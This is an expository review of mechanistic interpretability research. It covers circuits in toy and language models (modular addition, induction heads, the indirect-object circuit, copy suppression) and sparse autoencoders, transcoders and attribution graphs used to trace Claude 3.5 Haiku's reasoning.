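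Research in 2026 has turned to why training produces waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron in a two-layer network ends up with. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with a single neuron need not settle on one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that much of the theory had assumed waves, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data instead.

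### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, a member that changes nothing when combined with another, and a way to undo every member. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Multiplying two of them means doing one reordering after the other, and the result can depend on which is done first.

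Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks trained on such groups generalise the circle trick. In their account, the network represents each reordering by a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. Stander and colleagues studied the same networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), but found that nearly every neuron sorts the reorderings into a few classes, called cosets, and gives nearly the same value to all members of a class. One class might contain every reordering that moves the first object to third place. The network could then find the answer by combining many such distinctions.

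In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both descriptions of the neurons were accurate but incomplete. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For reorderings of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron is tied to a pair of these vectors, and a full circuit needs a neuron for every pair. This explained why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one type of four-dimensional matrix more often than another of the same size. The more common type shuffles as few as five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other shuffles at least ten and needs 100.

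McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They have not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and the full set of reorderings.

### Shorter proofs as a measure of understanding

Wu and colleagues could use a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) to compare the rival explanations without relying on which one looked more convincing. You can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation.

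Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The QK part of the head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The OV part copies whatever the head attends to. Given 17, 42, 5 and 41, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 42 and nearly all the rest on 41, so the output is 42.

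A compact proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights and a theorem that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the minimum too low to be useful, but it will still be valid. Wherever the explanation doesn't account for something, the program uses the worst case.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Three of them show the trade-off:

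| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with no explanation | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The split into QK and OV parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the head's preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy saves so much work because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs built from a given set of four numbers, the mathematics of softmax ensures that it is right on the original input too. The third strategy also groups small numbers together, since the head hardly attends to them. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was better for networks whose QK part came closer to weighting numbers purely by size, which suggests that more faithful explanations lead to better guarantees.

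Unstructured error is the main obstacle. The preference for size is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the QK part, so ignoring everything else does little harm. But the QK part is a product of several matrices, and the proofs that need the least computation simplify each matrix separately. Each simplification leaves a small error, and without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to assume that they all add up. A hundred random errors of plus or minus 1 typically come to about 10, but the worst case is 100. In the networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proofs no longer gave a useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

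Yip and colleagues used the approach to test their integral. They obtained a meaningful limit on the MLP layer's error with computation proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on every pair.

Wu and colleagues tested how much accuracy they could prove from each explanation for 100 networks trained on S5. From their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. From the coset explanation alone, they could guarantee only 0% for all 100. Wu and colleagues' explanation also gave a guarantee of 0% for about half of the networks, and on inspection many of these worked differently from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks still had the properties that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues had described.

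Ablation-style tests had not exposed the problem. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results supported the same conclusion as before. A strong guarantee is therefore better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. A weak guarantee is less informative, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have done so inefficiently.

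All these proofs required someone to write a new strategy for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate a strategy automatically from a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single set of features. It tests the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The proof treats features as acting separately, so every interaction between them adds to the error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60%, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The errors remained too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer.

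### A readable board and a long list of rules

The board game Othello has short rules, but a network trained on it seems to have learned a long solution. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without ever giving it a picture of the board.

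The researchers then trained probes, small auxiliary networks that read a property from activations, and recovered the contents of each square. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Only nonlinear probes worked well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that in 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simple representation, in which directions in activation space encode whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones.

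In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven other language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But a network does not always use the board representation that can be read from it. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer network also represents the board linearly, but only deeper networks use this representation to predict moves.

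*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 essay by Lin and colleagues, argues that the model works out the board from a list of moves using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. A programmer would instead write one short loop that starts from the new disc and searches in eight directions. One of the model's rules might be that if a player who holds e4 plays c4 while the opponent holds d4, then d4 changes colour. There are about a thousand such cases, counting every starting square, direction and length of line.

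*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules by fitting individual neurons with decision trees, flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the board. The evidence for overlapping rules is less settled than the evidence that the model represents the board, since a model could contain both many local rules and a more general procedure. If the model uses only these rules, a person could understand any one of them in seconds and still have no short description of the model.

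### From arithmetic to language

Like the models with short D-RASP programs, the networks for modular addition show that ordinary training can produce a readable algorithm. But researchers chose conditions that favoured this result. The task is exactly defined, the mathematics was already familiar, and anyone can check all 12,769 inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never learned the general solution.

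No theory yet predicts when training will produce a readable algorithm. McCracken and colleagues found that giving a simple network a trainable embedding matrix or an extra layer makes it use a handful of frequencies instead of every possible one, and they do not know why. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, while larger models have many circuits for much harder tasks.

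Language has no equivalent of the formula for modular addition, so researchers cannot start with a known answer and look for it in the weights. Even a short definition of the task would not be enough to infer the algorithm a network learned. The rules of Othello fit in a paragraph, but a network trained on the game may have learned hundreds of special cases.

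## Attention heads and circuits in trained language models

Many of the best-known circuit results for full language models come from GPT-2 small. Some describe what a group of heads does on one type of sentence, and others describe what a single head does on any text. The second kind is harder to obtain but explains more of what the weights do.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence in two steps, as in the "Mr Dursley" example. Suppose a model has read "fig lamp nine oak fig". A previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded at "lamp" that the previous token was "fig". The induction head's QK part matches the second "fig" with that record, and its OV part copies "lamp" to the output. This takes at least two layers, because without the record nothing at "lamp" would match "fig".

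To find induction heads, researchers give a model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measure how strongly each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A random head would score about 0.01. The best heads in eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, this measure improved just as induction heads formed during training, and removing the heads made it worse. For models of up to 12 billion parameters, the evidence included a few heads that both copied random sequences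 and matched more abstract patterns, but they called these examples only suggestive.

If a prompt lists "France: Paris" and several similar pairs, a model will complete "Japan:" with "Tokyo". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues showed that another type of head helps with this by producing a vector that encodes the task, in this case naming the capital. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes it carry out the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

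In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads rank near the top for both roles, but heads that score high on one tend to score fairly high on the other. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of each type while sparing the top 2% of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example.

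Much of the disagreement with the earlier work came from using one name for two abilities. On the older measure, which compares the 500th token with the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads formed after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

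Even simple copying depends on MLP layers as well as attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* also describes removing the best induction head from each model. The effect on copying was clear in three models but weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer next to the head did comparable or greater damage. In a model with 70 million parameters, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

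Induction heads also exist in commercial models, where they can match more than identical tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. When a poem reaches "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. Its QK part matches the "ee" sound, but its OV part copies as an ordinary induction head does. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The same description fits these heads if they match a property of the token instead of the token itself.

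### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

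They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its output along one route with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. The heads they found belong to seven classes:

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records its position |
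| Previous-token | "went" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | second "John" | Uses that record to attend to "went", which also reveals where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Passes this information on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its score |
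| Backup name mover | "to" | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The weights support part of this account. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of various names by a name mover's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The information about "John" is mainly the name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. Changing the position that the duplicate-token and induction heads signal did at least 88% as much damage as disabling the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name did less than 8%.

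Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this test doesn't show which explanation is more complete.

The test of completeness removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares the remaining logit differences:

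incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model should harm both about equally. It did when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They could not identify what the heads in those sets had in common. The circuit did better on minimality, which requires every head in it to matter: removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one setting.

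The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

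All these tests left the MLP layers in place. Removing every MLP layer after the first makes the model unable to do the task, and the circuit does not explain what those layers contribute.

### Heads that take over after ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally contributed little, copied the name instead. Researchers often judge a part's importance by removing it, and this kind of compensation can make them underestimate it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation when language models recall facts, and raises the question of whether the head that normally produces the output or the one that replaces it is responsible for it.

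Some of the repair comes from rescaling, not from another head taking over. A model rescales the residual stream before computing its output, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step magnifies everything that is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) roughly estimates that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Researchers can prevent this by holding the scale fixed during the ablation. They can also hold the attention patterns of other heads fixed so that those heads don't attend elsewhere in response.

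### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

The 87% figure applies to one way of removing heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Removing connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, generally lowered it. In the version that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit had a larger logit difference than the complete model.

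A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average those. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives the circuit a score of 100%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit likewise reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

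Miller and colleagues used networks compiled from known programs to find out which ablation method is right. In one network, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. An earlier benchmark had counted such connections as part of the correct circuit, and so gave lower scores to three automatic methods that replace values with ones from other inputs. When they used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

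They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zeroing all activations outside the indirect-object circuit would test whether the circuit can predict that a name comes next. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences supplies that information, so it tests only the choice of name. A faithfulness score can therefore be meaningful only for a stated question. The wide variation in scores between sentences is a more serious problem, because an explanation that fits only on average is a poor guide to any particular output.

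### Inputs outside the template

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the indirect-object circuit on sentences that repeat the right name, "Mary", as well as the wrong one, "John". The circuit outperforms the full model on them, which counts against it as an explanation of the model. This happens because the test cuts every connection from an input token to the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so repeating "Mary" has no effect. Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brings the circuit close to the model again. The model still uses all the heads in the original circuit, which had left out some of their connections.

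Other tasks show larger failures. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the type of item. They used an automatic method to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and tested each circuit on the other variants. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. In a task where the model had to say which object was in a given box, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

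They also ran the method on a mixture of sums and box questions. It returned a single circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit found for each task alone scored near or below zero on the other. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group.

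Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for every prompt. For each head, their method finds a small set of signals from earlier parts of the model that are required for the head to attend to a given token. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small fall into groups by the order of the names. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which used sparse autoencoders, had already found differences between "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", although it largely confirmed the original circuit. Small changes of wording make more difference in Pythia, a family of open research models.

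Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal in a few words. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in a Pythia model and 31% in Google's larger Gemma-2 2B. Passing means only that a description predicts better than chance which texts have a strong signal.

A circuit for a single prompt doesn't merge several mechanisms into one, but it describes only one run of the model, and in GPT-2 small it has about 150 connections. To explain the weights, these circuits would have to fall into a few types, with a rule for when each applies. Grouping them by name order is a step in that direction.

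### One head on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain everything one head in GPT-2 small does. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more probable.

The evidence comes partly from the weights. McDougall and colleagues summarised the head's OV and QK tables of token pairs with one rule each, because the complete tables are too large to read. In the OV table, 85% of tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. In the QK table, for 96% of tokens, predicting the token draws more attention to it than to any other token. The tables describe idealised inputs, but the OV rule also held in 78% of the cases in real text where the head attended strongly to a token.

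They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. The reduced head could attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and could only lower the score of the token it attended to. The share of the head's effect that this explains is

1 − D_reduced / D_removed

D is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the change. D_reduced is the value for the reduced head, and D_removed is the value when the head's direct effect on the output is replaced with its average. The result was 76.9% over a large sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. The explanation doesn't specify exactly when the head will suppress a token, or by how much.

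This is the same head that Wang and colleagues had identified as a negative name mover. It worked against the right answer in their sentences because it was following a general rule, and the name movers had already predicted a name that appears earlier in the text. The rule also explains some of the compensation after ablation. Without the name movers, the two negative heads have less to suppress and stop pushing "Mary" down. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair in this task to the negative heads. The backup heads work differently, and the researchers could not fully explain what triggers them.

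Researchers found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies heads that lower the score of a repeated name in models of three sizes, up to a billion parameters, and traces how these heads develop during training. The models first learn to copy the name, which makes their predictions worse, and later learn to suppress it.

### Heads with several unrelated roles

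Copy suppression is a favourable case because one rule covers most of what the head does. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also connects the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three roles produce clearly separate groups of activations and account for most of the examples the team saw.

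Knowing a head's role does not reveal the limits of that role. When the team tested each year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the tokeniser splits all these years in the same way. Nothing in the examples or the analysis of individual cases had suggested a cutoff.

Another head attends from a country to a city outside that country. In 98% of 185 test sentences, each listing four cities in a country and one foreign city, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The same pattern appears in its query and key vectors. But many of the texts that activate the head most strongly do not clearly fit the pattern, and some are not about places. The test results are good evidence that the head picks out foreign cities, but that is only part of what it does.

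### Why a head attends where it does

Anthropic's attribution graphs, used in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), show which features influence which others but take the attention patterns as given. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

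They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Feature f has a direction u_f, and its strength is a_f at position i, where the head is looking from, and b_f at position j, where it might look. Putting the two sums into the formula for an attention score gives a term for every pair of features:

s_ij ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g · u_fᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) u_g / √d_k

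The sum also includes terms for constants and for whatever the features don't capture. The strengths a_f and b_g depend on the text, but the factor between them is the same for every text because it depends only on the weights and the chosen features. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to a token.

In the Sally example, one set of heads marks the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues prevented these heads from matching the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests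 that other heads had been compensating.

The researchers also used the method to study how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question.

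The formula explains the raw scores, but softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores too. A full account of why a head attended to one token therefore also has to explain why it attended less to the others, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. The features are also incomplete. In a multiple-choice question, the team showed that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not trace much of how the model had worked out which answer was correct, because the features did not capture part of the activations.

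*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another way to break attention scores into readable parts, using small groups of directions in a head's query and key vectors. The paper reports results for the open models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

### Arithmetic in language models

Two groups have given different explanations of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles like those in the modular-addition networks with a straight line that tracks size. They proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models use a collection of rules of thumb. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns,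 such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. One mainly describes how the model represents numbers, and the other describes what single neurons do. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, as it would if the model represented numbers on a circle with ten steps. McCracken and colleagues gave a similar description of the small modular-addition networks, in which each neuron narrows down the possible answers and the correct answer is consistent with every neuron.

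The disagreement is about whether one formula generates the neurons' rules. If it does, a person could learn the formula and predict how neurons respond to new sums. Otherwise, the explanation is a list of rules, which may be long and have gaps. Some neurons in a model might also follow a formula while others need a list.

Circuit studies do not settle whether language models add numbers using waves or rules of thumb. Rai, Geva and Yao compared five pairs of addition variants in Llama 3.1-8B. In three pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked for the other. In the other two, only one of the circuits did. This suggests that the model mostly uses the same parts for both variants, but identifying those parts doesn't show how they add.

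Models can also have more than one method for the same type of sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first works out 18+5. The heads that check whether a banana is yellow also check this sum, by comparing the "5" with a feature for numbers that are five apart. An explanation of how a model produces sums may therefore not explain how it checks them.

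### How much of a model these circuits cover

The indirect-object circuit includes 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%, but describes what they do on only one type of sentence. Copy suppression explains about three quarters of one head's direct effect on ordinary text. Neither result explains the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of the weights in each layer of GPT-2. No published circuit analysis comes close to accounting for everything that even this small model does.

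Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention computations are spread over several heads, so explaining the heads one at a time may not be enough. They would prefer to split a whole attention layer into units with one role each, but they write that nobody yet knows how. Transcoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's computation as a few active features, approximately do this for MLP layers. The existing methods for attention layers give each unit a single output direction. A head that copies any token it attends to needs a different direction for each token, so these methods divide one simple behaviour into many features.

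## What intermediate activations reveal and leave out

MLP layers are hard to explain one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train separate networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to rewrite activations as features that a person can name. In 2025, researchers used such features to trace part of how a commercial language model answers a question. But these networks learn from recorded activations and can reproduce them well without following the steps the model takes.

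### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token position, and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and each entry of z is the strength of that feature on the current token. The standard training objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, is to minimise the average over many recorded activations of

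‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Suppose that x contains a single feature with strength 2, whose direction has length 1. The autoencoder then minimises (2 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the feature gets a strength of 1.8, and a feature with a true strength below 0.2 is set to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead. For example, TopK keeps only the k strongest.

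Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 73,728 features on Google's Gemma-2 2B, whose residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. They allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active for each token.

Researchers usually examine a feature by listing the texts that activate it most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and the output tokens it makes more likely. Early studies of small transformers found features for DNA sequences and for legal terminology. A large dictionary has too many features to label by hand, so researchers often use another language model to label them from the example texts.

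### From contents to computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, y. Its formulas are the same as the autoencoder's, except that the reconstruction error is ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the predicted output. The transcoder acts as a much wider replacement for the layer, with few units active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found their features at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as those of autoencoders.

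Transcoders also make it easier to connect features to each other. An autoencoder feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through the layer's nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Transcoder features replace those neurons. The dot product of the direction a transcoder feature writes and the direction a later feature reads is called a virtual weight, and it is the same for every text, although how strongly the first feature activates still depends on the text.

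Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version that covers all layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, k, and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and a charge for each active feature i:

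Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i)

The vector w_i contains everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately strong one, and the total penalty approximates the number of active features.

### Tracing an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting the features of a cross-layer transcoder for a model's MLP layers and keeping the original attention layers. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction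 error of 21.7%.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer as an "error node", and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values they had in the original model. The output then matches the original exactly, because the corrections guarantee it. Features now affect each other in simple proportion. If a feature s has strength a_s, and its connection to a later feature t has strength w_st, it contributes

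A_st = a_s × w_st

to the input of t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

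The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model name something that was not a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

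Graphs can also reveal steps that no one could infer from the output. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to end the second line with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

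These examples were chosen because they worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* adds that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

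Sometimes the errors hide everything of interest. Haiku refuses a request to write malware when the request is disguised with misspellings and random capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the request. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Finding this required comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

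An attribution graph, like any circuit for a single prompt, covers only one run of the model. The fixed connections between features, called virtual weights, are a better candidate for explaining the learned weights. Ameisen and colleagues studied these connections on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and could interpret most of them. One feature, for example, responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. A reader could apply such a rule to a sum that no one had traced. But outside narrow domains, they found most connections hard to understand, partly because overlapping features produce large virtual weights that never affect the output.

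### Structure the model does not use

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that studying the activations of one layer at a time is likely to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". Activations inherit patterns from the data, and the model may ignore many of these patterns. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve in the training data. The network may treat the two numbers as unrelated, but anyone who plots its activations will see the curve and may mistake it for something the network has learned.

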